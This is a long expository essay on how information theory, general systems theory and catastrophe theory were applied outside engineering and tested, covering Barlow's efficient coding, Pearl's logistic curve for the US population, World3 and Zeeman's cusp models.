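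Miller concluded that the limit on immediate memory applies to chunks, meaning groups that a person already knows as units. Someone who has learned to hear 101 as "five" can store three binary digits as one chunk, and one experimenter who trained himself to recode digits this way could repeat about 40 of them. Psychologists have since lowered the usual estimate from about seven chunks to about four, but they still measure the limit in chunks. Information theory had suggested that the limit would be a fixed number of bits. That prediction was wrong, but it was precise enough to test, and its failure helped show psychologists that memory depends on how people group items.

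### Organisms and eyes

At the University of Illinois, the physician Henry Quastler tried to measure how much information it takes to specify an organism. In 1953, he and the physicist Sydney Dancoff calculated that specifying a human body atom by atom would take about 2 × 10²⁸ bits. They thought its essential complexity was far smaller, between 10⁵ and 10¹² bits. The range was wide because entropy depends on a list of alternatives and their probabilities, and nobody knew which arrangements of molecules counted as alternatives or how probable each was. A better estimate would not have helped much, because nobody can tell what an instruction does by counting the bits in the whole set. By 1958, Quastler had conceded that information theory had not yet led biologists to any new facts. Biochemists deciphered the genetic code in the 1960s by giving cell extracts synthetic RNA and seeing which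 proteins they made.

Newer estimates have the same difficulty. Zheng and Meister allow 2 bits for each of the genome's 3 billion bases, which gives 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. They call this a vast overestimate of what the genome contributes to the brain, because it counts every possible sequence, including those that wouldn't produce a working brain.

Neuroscientists had an easier time, because they can control what a sensory cell receives and record what it sends. One early project was to estimate the information in a nerve impulse. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) explains that the answer depends on how small a difference in timing matters. If differences of a few milliseconds matter, a cell that fires a few times a second could convey up to ten bits per impulse. Experimenters have since measured between one and four bits for many types of neuron.

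In 1961 the British physiologist Horace Barlow applied information theory to the design of sensory systems, proposing that sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy, so that they use few impulses on what the animal could have predicted. This efficient-coding hypothesis has testable consequences. Suppose a cell has four distinguishable levels of response. If 70 percent of the signals in its surroundings produce one level and 10 percent produce each of the others, its output has an entropy of 1.36 bits. If the cell adjusts its sensitivity so that all four levels occur equally often, the entropy rises to 2 bits, the maximum for four levels.

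Simon Laughlin tested this in 1981 on cells in the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast. He first measured the contrasts in natural scenes, such as woodland and lakeside vegetation. If a cell uses all its response levels equally often, its response to a given contrast should be proportional to the share of natural contrasts below that contrast. Laughlin could therefore predict the whole shape of the response curve before comparing it with recordings from the flies. The recorded responses followed the predicted curve closely.

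Later experiments tested the hypothesis on cells whose surroundings change. In 2000 Naama Brenner, William Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck showed flies patterns that moved over a narrow or a wide range of speeds. A motion-sensitive neuron stretched or compressed its response to suit the range, using the scale that conveyed the most information.

Efficient coding is the most successful application of information theory outside engineering, at least for cells near the senses. These cells come close to meeting Shannon's conditions. Experimenters can measure how probable different signals are in the animal's habitat, the signals arrive in great numbers, and a cell can do its job regardless of what they mean. The case is weaker deeper in the brain, and Barlow himself wrote in 2001 that he had overemphasized compression.

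### Why psychologists lost interest

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked in 2003 what had happened to information theory in psychology. His main answer was that Shannon's theory treats the possible messages as a set with no internal structure. Entropy depends only on a list of probabilities, so shuffling which message has which probability doesn't change it. But a person who identifies ten tones by loudness will often confuse the third with the fourth and almost never with the ninth. Psychologists want to explain that pattern, and entropy can't explain it because it ignores which tones resemble each other.

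Luce's answer also helps explain the exceptions to Hick's law. Two tasks can have the same entropy even if a vibration under a finger directly indicates which key to press in one, while the subject has to learn which lamp stands for which key in the other. Zaslavsky (2024) revisited Luce's argument using representations of meaning, in a talk with the same title as Luce's paper, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*

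### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister revived the ambitions of the 1950s by proposing a single information rate for human behavior. A typist who produces 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, by Shannon's 1951 estimate, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates in tasks that depend less on hand movement. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits during the inspection, or 11.8 bits per second.

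"The Unbearable Slowness of Being," by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that a skilled typist produces about 10 bits of information per second. By comparison, the eye's 6 million cone cells could each transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in all. The ratio of sensory input to behavior is then about 100 million, and Zheng and Meister know of no explanation for it. But the two figures measure different things. The eye's figure is a capacity that the cones would reach only with ideal input, while the typist's counts only the keystrokes that affect the text.

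The behavioral rate also varies more than one would expect from the headline. Their table runs from 4.9 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing drawings, and some entries depend heavily on assumptions. In the drawing experiment, most viewers named two objects in half a second. With 1,000 possible nouns, that is 20 bits, or 40 bits per second, but with 30,000 nouns it would be about 60 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are rough, but an error of this size hardly affects a ratio of 100 million. They also say they don't regard information theory as "a magic bullet", citing "The Bandwagon".

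Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist acknowledged in the paper, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, also a neuroscientist, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a formal reply, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", in 2025.

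Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses solving a Rubik's cube as an example. A solver makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, but each turn requires fine control of the fingers and constant correction by touch and sight. The 10 bits include the choices but not this control. A measure that counted every muscle would give a larger number, but for a different quantity.

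Zheng and Meister made one advance prediction. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to overcome the slowness of communicating through fingers, and they predict that with a Neuralink implant his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. The speech implant they cite decoded up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed, which is too slow to test the limit. Jiang also expects diminishing returns from more electrodes, but notes that all the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang considers it still an empirical question whether there is a faster stream of plans or meanings behind that behavior.

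## General systems theory and the search for laws shared by all systems

Unlike cybernetics, which came out of wartime engineering, general systems theory came out of biology. It had the wider aim of stating principles that hold for anything made of interacting parts. Ludwig von Bertalanffy presented the idea to a philosophy seminar at the University of Chicago in 1937, but then left his drafts unpublished because theory had a poor reputation among biologists. In *An Outline of General System Theory*, the main statement of the theory in English, von Bertalanffy (1950) suggested that it could serve the sciences of interaction as Aristotle's logic had served the classifying sciences of antiquity.

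### Open systems and equifinality

The biological problem dated from the 1890s, when Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo and each grew into a complete larva. Two fused embryos also produced a single normal larva. Driesch concluded that no physical process could do this and that a soul-like factor must be guiding development. *Systemics and Cybernetics in a Historical Perspective* (François, 1999) states that the resulting controversy over vitalism occupied developmental biology for more than 40 years.

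Von Bertalanffy answered that Driesch had the wrong physics in mind. Textbook thermodynamics dealt with closed systems, which exchange no matter with their surroundings and whose final state depends on how they start. If molecules in a sealed vessel change back and forth between two forms at equal rates, 20 molecules end up as about 10 of each form, and 200 as about 100 of each. An organism is an open system, with matter flowing in and out. In a tank that gains 10 liters an hour and loses a fifth of its contents every hour, the volume Q obeys dQ/dt = 10 − 0.2Q. It settles at 50 liters, where loss equals gain, whether the tank starts empty or with 200 liters. Von Bertalanffy used the term equifinality for reaching the same end state from different starts and by different routes.

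This was a good reply to the claim that sea urchin development violates physics. But von Bertalanffy went too far in holding that any open system that reaches a steady state must show equifinality. He noted that his own equations generally have several stationary states. An open system can end up in different states from different starts, much as cells with the same genes become muscle or nerve.

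The tank also does not explain how half an embryo makes a whole larva. Von Bertalanffy admitted that nobody could yet trace the process in detail, and offered what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle". Von Bertalanffy pointed out that economics professors can explain markets in this sense without being millionaires. Embryologists later supplied much of the detail by tracing the signals between cells.

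Equifinality also distinguished von Bertalanffy's theory from cybernetics. In *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, Drack and Pouvreau (2015) describe the two as parallel projects. General systems theory began in basic science and took the open system as its basic model, while cybernetics began in technology and took feedback as its model. Von Bertalanffy considered feedback a special case because it needs a fixed arrangement of sensor, signal and effector, and an early embryo regulates itself before it has any such organs.

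The two models can nevertheless share an equation. The tank's equation can be written as dQ/dt = 0.2(50 − Q), which also describes a controller that measures the gap between the contents and a goal of 50 liters and closes a fifth of it per hour. The tank has no sensor and no goal. Only inspecting the plumbing could show which system produced a given record of water levels.

### From a recurring equation to a general science

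Physicists already knew that the same differential equations describe the flow of liquids, heat and electric current. *Beginnings of General System Theory* quotes von Bertalanffy's complaint that hardly anyone had considered what this made possible outside physics. He called such recurring equations isomorphic laws.

To derive them, he defined a system as a set of interacting elements in which each element's rate of change depends on the amounts of all of them. For a single element of amount Q, this reduces to dQ/dt = f(Q), and f can be written as a series, a₁Q + a₂Q² + a₃Q³ and so on. The series has no constant term if an amount that starts at zero stays at zero. Keeping only a₁Q gives the exponential law, which von Bertalanffy also found in the number of publications on fruit flies. Keeping a₂Q² too, with a₂ negative, gives the logistic curve, the S shape of the bacteria in the flask. He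 also applied the logistic curve to chemical reactions that speed themselves up and to railways, where existing lines attract traffic and industry, which require more lines, until the network is saturated.

Von Bertalanffy's third example, the allometric equation, relates the sizes of two parts that grow at different rates. If an organ grows by 6 percent a month and the body by 4 percent, both continuously, then the organ's size varies as the body's size to the power 6/4, or 1.5. When the body is four times as large, the organ is eight times as large. He interpreted this as competition, with the organ taking a share of the body's new material in proportion to its present size.

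He then gave the same interpretation to Pareto's law, by which the number of people with a given income varies as a power of that income. The two formulas look alike, but the explanation doesn't carry over. An organ and a body grow together over time, while Pareto's law relates a head count to an income level on a single date, and a head count does not compete for a share of anything.

Von Bertalanffy stressed that he had reached these laws "in a purely formal way", with no assumptions about what the elements were. He concluded from this that a general science of systems exists. Such a science would keep researchers from rediscovering the same principle in different fields, let them use simple models for complicated subjects, and protect them from loose analogies.

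The derivation supports much less than that, because almost any smooth function looks like the first terms of such a series when Q is small. The logistic ceiling lies at Q = −a₁/a₂, where the second term has grown as large as the first, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that the third term is still negligible there. That has to be checked against counts of the population or the railway lines. Von Bertalanffy also offered a more modest explanation, that equations recur because scientists have only a limited stock of simple ones and use them everywhere. To the extent that this is the reason, the recurrence reflects mathematical convenience and needs no science of systems to explain it.

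### A ceiling for the United States

The logistic curve had already had a demanding test. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, fitted it to the population of the United States. They did not know that Pierre-François Verhulst had published the same curve in 1838, which is just the sort of duplication von Bertalanffy hoped to prevent. They made the curve pass through the censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910. In millions, with t as the number of years after 1790, their result is approximately

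P = 197.3 / (1 + 49.2e^(−0.0313t)).

As t grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and P approaches its ceiling of 197.3 million. Later censuses compare with the curve as follows (counts from 1960 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add about a million people).

| Year | Curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 |
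| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 |

The curve predicted the population reasonably well for thirty years, and in 1950 the error was just over 1 percent. Then the postwar baby boom took the population far above the curve, and by 1967 it had passed the curve's upper limit. Pearl's estimate for the world was also too low. In 1936 he and Sophia Gould put the maximum world population at about 2.65 billion, but it passed that figure in the 1950s.

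The logistic equation treats the growth rate and the ceiling as constants, which is often reasonable for bacteria in a flask. But people change how many children they want, how much food an acre yields and who may immigrate, and the equation doesn't account for these changes. Pearl allowed for a new cycle of growth, with a new logistic curve, when a society's economy changed fundamentally, as he thought Germany's had with industrialization. This protects the law from refutation, but it also means the ceiling can't serve as a prediction unless someone can tell in advance when a new cycle will begin.

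Von Bertalanffy's own equation for animal growth has done much better. He assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to its surface area and breaks it down in proportion to its weight, w. This gives dw/dt = ηw^(2/3) − κw, where η and κ are constants. Since weight is roughly proportional to the cube of length, the equation for length l is dl/dt = E − kl, where E and k are new constants. It has the same form as the equation for the tank. Growth stops at l* = E/k, and an animal that starts from a negligible length reaches l*(1 − e^(−kt)) at age t. For a fish with a final length of 100 cm and k = 0.2 per year, the formula gives 18 cm after one year, 63 cm after five and 86 cm after ten.

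Fisheries biologists still use this curve. They estimate l* and k for each stock from the lengths and ages of its fish, reading age from the rings in the ear bones. Ray Beverton and Sidney Holt built the equation into their 1957 theory of fishing, a method for calculating how the catch depends on fishing effort and on the age at which fish are large enough for the nets to hold.

The growth curve's limits are fairly clear. Von Bertalanffy reported that in insect larvae and snails metabolism rises in proportion to weight instead of surface area. If tissue-building also rises in proportion to weight, the two terms combine into (η − κ)w and growth is exponential, with no final size. Biologists still dispute the exponent of 2/3 for other animals, and many young fish grow more linearly than the curve implies. These limits do little harm, because users check the fit against each fish stock and need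 not assume the curve holds for all growing things.

### What follows from a shared form?

The philosopher Carl Hempel made the central objection at a 1951 symposium on the theory. He argued that noticing a shared form in two laws does not deepen anyone's understanding of either subject, because scientists explain a phenomenon by bringing it under a law, and only empirical work in the relevant field can show that the law applies. In 1956, Roger Buck criticized a group of behavioral scientists around James Grier Miller, a psychologist and physician. Buck could think of nothing that would not count as a system, which left the concept empty. Like Hempel, he also doubted the value of formal similarities. If two systems behaved in formally similar ways, he saw no reason to conclude anything further about either.

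In reply to such objections, von Bertalanffy agreed that vague analogies were dangerous. Comparing the state to an organism, for example, could justify a totalitarian state. But he said an isomorphism is more than an analogy, and his example was the law of gravitation, which applies to Newton's apple, the planets and the tides, although they have little else in common. All three, however, move because of the same force, which physicists can measure separately in each case. Bacteria and publications on fruit flies have no such common cause, so his example supports comparing systems that share a mechanism but gives little support for comparing systems that share only an equation.

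He also argued, with better reason, that the theory raised new problems about systems with many interacting parts. The equations of the mathematician Vito Volterra imply that two species competing for the same resources are worse off than a predator and its prey, because competition eventually eliminates the species with the smaller capacity for growth, while predator and prey rise and fall in cycles. Von Bertalanffy suggested that this might have sociological implications, but he did not develop the suggestion into a forecast, for example about rival firms or languages, that a researcher could test against data.

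Miller went furthest in producing testable claims. According to *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics* (Umpleby and Dent, 1999), he held that living systems exist at seven levels, from the cell to the supranational organization, and that each level has the same 19 critical subsystems for processing matter, energy and information. In *Living Systems* (1978), Miller wanted to examine "cross-level formal identities", and he listed 173 hypotheses, many of them meant to hold at more than one level.

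His group had properly tested one of the hypotheses, on information overload. They fed signals at increasing rates to nerve fibers, parts of the visual system, individual people, small groups and a laboratory model of an organization. At every level, output rose with input, then flattened and eventually fell, and the maximum rate was lower for organizations than for cells. This is real evidence of a pattern shared across levels, though one would expect output to flatten in anything that takes time to handle each signal. Few of the other hypotheses had a comparable test.

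The philosopher David Berlinski made the harshest attack in *On Systems Analysis* (1976), arguing that systems theorists had borrowed the mathematics of physics for subjects that lacked the measurements and established laws that make it work. Shalizi, in the notebook page *General Systems Theory* (1997), compared the book to fire-bombing. He once recommended it, but now thinks that some of its criticisms are fully deserved and others are unfair or based on misunderstanding. He is also critical of the field, asking why a "general theory of systems" should be more respectable than a "theory of things in general". He found interesting papers in the field's yearbook, but no general theory of systems.

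Recent defenders claim less than von Bertalanffy sometimes did. Drack and Pouvreau prefer the name "general systemology" and present it as a framework in which cybernetic and biological models complement each other. The International Society for the Systems Sciences' *General System Theory by Bertalanffy* locates the theory's continuing value in its "invitation to search" for principles that transfer between fields. That fairly describes a research program and answers the charge that the theory overreaches, but it doesn't answer Buck's question about what the search had found.

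### World3

The best-known forecast made with systems tools came from a separate tradition, system dynamics. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this method to build computer models of factories and cities out of stocks, flows and feedback loops. According to Umpleby and Dent, the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei invited him to a meeting about population, resources and pollution, and Forrester drafted a world model on the flight home. His colleagues, including Donella and Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, developed it into World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*.

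World3 links population, industrial capital, farming, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more capital produces more output to reinvest. Deaths and the wearing out of machinery slow this growth. As the richest deposits run out, industry has to devote more of its capital to obtaining resources, which leaves less to invest. Once investment no longer replaces worn-out machinery, industrial output falls. Farming depends on industrial inputs, so food production falls too, and the death rate rises.

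A logistic population slows as it nears its ceiling because the limit acts at once. The limits in World3 act late, since pollution takes years to cause damage and a young population keeps growing after birth rates drop. The model therefore tends to overshoot and collapse, for much the same reason that a controller with delayed signals overcorrects. Doubling the resources in the 1972 runs did not prevent collapse, because industry then grew until pollution caused its decline.

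*The Limits to Growth* described its model runs as showing tendencies, not exact predictions. It did conclude that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends of the time continued, a claim that cannot be shown false before 2072.

In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with data on ten variables. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which output declines without a collapse. The scenario in which societies deliberately stabilize population and output fitted worst. In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original standard run.

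These comparisons show that World3 described several decades of growth reasonably well, which many long-range models would not have done. They are weak evidence about the collapse, because nearly all the data come from before the peaks, and very different futures can follow similar pasts. For example, a logistic population that starts at 10 million and initially grows by about 2 percent a year reaches 26.7 million after fifty years if its ceiling is 1 billion, and 27.0 million if its ceiling is 2 billion, a difference too small to detect in any real census.

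Recalibration doesn't remove the difficulty, because it finds the parameters that best fit past data while assuming that the model's feedback loops, which produced the collapse, are correct. Some variables are also hard to measure. For example, World3 has a single stock of persistent pollution, which Herrington had to represent with carbon dioxide and plastics. Her two best-fitting scenarios had barely begun to diverge when her data ended, so the evidence that could distinguish them will come from the next few decades.

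## Catastrophe theory and its collapse in the 1970s

In catastrophe theory, a catastrophe is any sudden change of state that results from a gradual change in conditions, such as the buckling of a beam under a slowly growing load. René Thom hoped to classify such changes without knowing what produced them, whereas World3's builders had to write down each of the feedback loops that cause its collapses. Thom's 1972 book *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* was largely about embryos, in which cells that begin alike turn into distinct tissues. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave the theory its name and applied it to psychology, economics and politics.

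### What Thom proved

The theorem covers systems that settle at a minimum of a potential, a smooth function of the system's state, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The potential's shape depends on conditions called control parameters. As these change slowly, the minimum moves and the system follows it. If the minimum disappears, the system jumps to another one.

A minimum disappears by merging with a neighboring maximum. When they merge, the slope and curvature of the potential are both zero. The slope is zero at every equilibrium, so zero curvature is the only extra condition, and adjusting one control is enough to meet it. Two controls can meet two extra conditions, which allows three equilibria to merge at one point. By Thom's theorem, a typical potential with at most four controls takes one of seven standard forms near any such merger, after a smooth change of variables.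 One control gives only the fold. A second adds the cusp, a third adds the swallowtail and two umbilics, and a fourth adds the butterfly and one more umbilic.

The list stays the same however many variables describe the system's state. Even if there are billions, only one or two behave unusually near the merger, so a modeler can ignore the rest. This made the theorem look suitable for brains and societies. But the list grows to eleven forms with five controls, and becomes infinite with more than five. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) notes that Hassler Whitney had already described the fold and the cusp in 1955.

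Most applications used the cusp, whose potential is V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx, where x is the state and a and b are the controls. The equilibria are the points where the slope of V is zero, so x³ − ax − b = 0. If a is positive, the curve x³ − ax has a local maximum of 2(a/3)^(3/2) and a local minimum of −2(a/3)^(3/2). There are three equilibria when b lies between these values, which is equivalent to 4a³ > 27b². The middle one is unstable because it is a local maximum of V, and the other two are stable. At a = 3, there are two stable states for b between −2 and 2.

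Suppose a stays at 3 and the system starts at x = −2 with b = −2. As b rises to 0, x rises to −1.73, and as b approaches 2, x approaches −1. There the lower state disappears and the system jumps to x = 2. If b then falls, the system stays in the upper state, passing x = 1.73 when b is 0, until b reaches −2 and x drops from 1 to −2. This delayed return is called hysteresis, and it means that the controls alone don't determine the state. At b = 0, x may be −1.73 or 1.73, depending on which state the system was in before.

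The theorem leaves out much of what is needed to apply the cusp to a real system. It doesn't identify which measurable quantities correspond to x, a and b. It assumes that a potential exists, but many systems have none. A system that cycles forever, for example, cannot always be moving downhill. The theorem also gives no scale for the axes. Robbin (2013) states the exact result for two controls in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*. The result treats two potentials as equivalent if a smooth change of variables, plus a term that depends only on the controls, turns one into the other. Such a change can stretch and bend the axes, so the thresholds at −2 and 2 correspond to nothing in a real system until someone measures them. The result also holds only near the merger, while a model of behavior usually needs the whole surface.

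### Dogs, hearts, markets and prisons

Zeeman's "Catastrophe Theory," a 1976 article in *Scientific American*, used an angry dog as its main example. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed judging a dog's rage by how far it opens its mouth and its fear by how far it flattens its ears. Zeeman made rage and fear the controls of a cusp, with behavior ranging from retreat to attack. In the model, an attacking dog that grows more frightened keeps attacking until the attack state disappears, and then it suddenly flees. The article's evidence is the plausible observation that a dog that is both angry and afraid is unlikely to stay neutral. It gives no measurements of dogs' ears, mouths and subsequent behavior. Zeeman conceded that the model was only phenomenological and could not yet be said to explain behavior.

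A version for fish that nest on coral reefs came closer to a prediction. Because of hysteresis, a fish chasing an intruder should give up farther from its nest than the point where a fish fleeing a larger intruder turns to fight. Measurements could have refuted this, but Zeeman reported none. Even a confirmation would have been weak evidence for the cusp, since any reluctance to switch between fleeing and attacking would have the same effect.

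In Zeeman's model of the heartbeat, the state also affects one of the controls. A relaxed muscle fiber stays at rest until a signal from the heart's pacemaker pushes the control past a threshold, and then it suddenly contracts. While the fiber is contracted, the control drifts back until the fiber suddenly relaxes and returns to rest until the next signal. Zeeman built the equations to reproduce three qualitative features: a resting state, a threshold and a sudden return. They are a variant of an oscillator that the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol had applied to the heart in the 1920s. By 1962 the physiologist Denis Noble had a model based on measured electric currents, which Zeeman's equations do not include. Noble's model could be used to work out what would happen if a drug blocked one of those currents.

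In the stock-market model, the state is the rate at which prices rise or fall. The two controls are excess demand for shares and the weight of speculators compared with long-term investors. A market dominated by speculators has two stable states, a boom and a slump, and a small fall in demand can turn a boom into a slump. The evidence was again the familiar pattern of sudden crashes and slow recoveries. Robbin sees two obstacles to forecasting with the model. Forecasters must decide what to measure, and the market adjusts to any forecast.

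The prison model did use data, from disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. Zeeman measured the inmates' "alienation" as the sum of punishments and segregations, and their "tension" as the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He interpreted the scattered points as lying on the two sheets of a cusp. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory, thinks most of this criticism was valid.

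### The attack and the replies

Expectations for catastrophe theory had grown very high. Smale (1978), reviewing Zeeman's collected papers, mentioned a lecture announcement that quoted a description of the theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*). In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the theory's applications in *Nature*, and Gina Kolata reported on the dispute in *Science* under the title "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes".

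The critics' main charge was that the models added nothing to what was already known. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) discussed a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard. Its controls are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and its jumps are sudden declarations of war and surrenders. They concluded that such a model was "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". The same charge applies to Zeeman's dog model. He chose a cusp because the dog's behavior seemed to come in two opposed forms with sudden switches between them, so the switches can't count as a successful prediction.

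They also argued that some surface will fit any set of points, so local data can never confirm a global shape. Rosser objects that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear model in economics. He is right that enough data could support a cusp over a wide range. But that support would come from the data, because Thom's theorem doesn't extend that far from the merger.

The mathematicians' objections were partly about the theorem's conditions. Guckenheimer (1973), in an early review of Thom's book, pointed out that time cannot serve as a control when a system only moves downhill on a potential, but many later applications used it as one. Smale, who had encouraged some early work on the theory, thought it had little substance and great pretensions. He argued that a good model starts from close study of the phenomenon, not from the mathematics.

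The physicist Michael Berry replied to Zahler and Sussmann in *Nature* with *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). Psychologists and management researchers defended the theory at greater length in *Behavioral Science*, where Terence Oliva and Christopher Capdevielle warned against discarding what was valuable in it along with what was flawed. The statistician Loren Cobb developed methods for estimating cusps from data. These answered the complaint that cusp models could not be tested properly, but they did not fix models whose variables were arbitrary.

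Thom largely sided with the critics. In 1983 he wrote that their complaint about the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He had never expected the theory to make numerical predictions, and thought its purpose was to classify analogies. Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014) quotes his response to the charge that he offered only a metaphor. Thom was flattered, because he thought that supplying a metaphor for a subject that had none was "already progress". That defense gives up any claim to a universal law of behavior, because a classification of analogies can suggest that a dog and a stock market might follow the same equation but can't show that they do.

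### Light caustics

The theory did much better where physicists already knew the potential, as with caustics, the bright lines or surfaces where a curved mirror or lens focuses light. One example is the pointed curve that sunlight makes in a cup of coffee. Light travels between two points along paths whose travel time is stationary, meaning that a slight change of path hardly alters it, so travel time can serve as the potential. The state is the place where a ray leaves the mirror or lens, and the controls are the coordinates of the point it reaches. A caustic forms where two or more of these rays merge. Because space has three dimensions, there are at most three controls, and Thom's theorem limits the stable caustics to folds, cusps and three kinds of special point.

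Berry and others combined this geometry with the wave theory of light. Rays alone would make a caustic infinitely bright, but the wave theory gives it a finite peak brightness, which grows as the wavelength shrinks, at a rate that depends on the type of caustic. Halving the wavelength multiplies the peak by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, at a fold and by 2^(1/2), or 1.41, at a cusp. In 1979 Berry, John Nye and Francis Wright calculated the whole diffraction pattern around one of the umbilics and found that it matched photographs of laser light shining through a water drop. Zeeman had reported in 1976 that Berry's predictions about caustics and fluid flow had passed experimental tests. These predictions were made in advance, and they succeeded because optics supplied the variables, the potential and the scale.

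Even a potential taken from physics doesn't always make the model accurate, though. Zeeman rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, in which the two states at b = 0 are ±√a. This predicts that the difference in density between liquid and gas vanishes at the critical point with an exponent of 0.5, but the measured exponent is about 0.33.

### Embryos and cell fates

Zeeman also had a success in Thom's original field. Vertebrate embryos form somites, the blocks of tissue that later become vertebrae and muscle, one pair after another from head to tail. In 1976 Zeeman and the biologist Jonathan Cooke proposed that a wave of sudden change sweeps along the embryo while a clock in the cells divides it into regular steps. In 1997 Olivier Pourquié's laboratory found a gene in chick embryos whose activity rises and falls every 90 minutes, the time the embryo takes to form one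 pair of somites. This confirmed the prediction of a clock, but none of Thom's seven forms contains one. Cooke and Zeeman had added it because of what biologists knew about somites.

More recent work treats a developing cell as a ball rolling through a landscape of valleys, an image that the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced and Thom admired. Each valley is a possible fate, and chemical signals reshape the terrain. David Rand and colleagues (2021) addressed the old objection that nobody had shown that such a landscape, or potential, exists. Using results by Smale, an earlier critic of the theory, they showed that a broad class of gene-network models can be represented as downhill motion, provided the cells settle into fixed states. They then listed every arrangement of three cell states that two adjustable parameters can produce.

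Meritxell Sáez and colleagues (2022) fitted such a landscape to mouse stem cells that were developing into nerve or other tissues. They counted the cells of each type after different doses and durations of two signals, estimated the landscape from some of the experiments, and used it to accurately predict the outcome of other combinations. The fitted landscape contained two kinds of decision. In one, a cell leaving its starting valley reaches a ridge between two others and can roll down either side. In the other, the cell has only one way out, and the signals determine which valley it leads to.

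This is a better test than any of Zeeman's psychological models had, because the researchers controlled the signals and the predictions could have failed. But it concerns new treatments of the same cells, so a biologist would need new measurements to show that the same landscape governs another tissue. Used this way, catastrophe theory is a model template, a method that can be applied in different fields but needs a new interpretation and new evidence in each.

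### Did economists discard too much?

Rosser argues that economists rejected the whole theory because of its worst applications. His best example is Zeeman's model of the stock market, which Zahler and Sussmann had called unscientific because its speculators follow trends instead of forming rational expectations. That objection was respectable in 1977 but is much less convincing now. American share prices fell 22 percent on October 19, 1987, and models that mix trend-followers with investors who judge what a share is worth have since become common. Rosser credits Zeeman with the essential insight behind these models, that a market's stability depends on the balance between the two groups.

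Some of the mathematics also survived without the name. Rosser describes Florian Wagener's 2003 study of how to manage a polluted lake, which uses a cusp from Thom's book without mentioning catastrophe theory. According to Thom, the same thing happened elsewhere. Aubin's *From Catastrophe to Chaos* quotes him as saying in 1991 that the theory's ambitions had been shipwrecked but its practice had succeeded.

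Rosser shows that some of the critics' arguments were poor and that economists still need models with sudden jumps. He doesn't show that they need Thom's classification, and he grants that the lack of a potential is a serious problem for many economic applications. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives a procedure for using the theory but concludes that its relevance to economics is limited. The theory also has little forecasting record in economics. In one of the few estimated models, Edwin Fischer and Werner Jammernegg used American data for 1957 to 1983 and located a cusp at about 7 percent unemployment and 7 percent expected inflation. The model described jumps in inflation that had already happened. The argument continues, and Velupillai (2025), in *John Barkley Rosser, Jr*, returned to Rosser's work on discontinuities.

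### Can tipping points be forecast?

The fold also suggests a way to anticipate a jump. In the cusp example, a system displaced slightly from a stable state returns at a rate proportional to the curvature of the potential, 3x² − a. With a = 3 and b = 0, the curvature at the lower state is 6. When b reaches 1.97, just short of the jump, x is −1.1 and the curvature is 0.63. The system then recovers about a tenth as fast, so the effects of random disturbances accumulate. Its variance rises, and successive measurements become more alike. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed these changes as generic early-warning signals for tipping points in ecosystems, climate and financial markets.

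Controlled experiments have supported the idea. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory bass to a lake in Michigan and detected warning signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Michael Pace and colleagues (2017) fertilized two lakes, and algae began to spread. They stopped fertilizing one lake as soon as the signals crossed preset limits, and its algae soon declined. They kept fertilizing the other, and a large bloom followed. Acting on the signals worked in this case, but the researchers already knew the cause because they were adding the fertilizer themselves.

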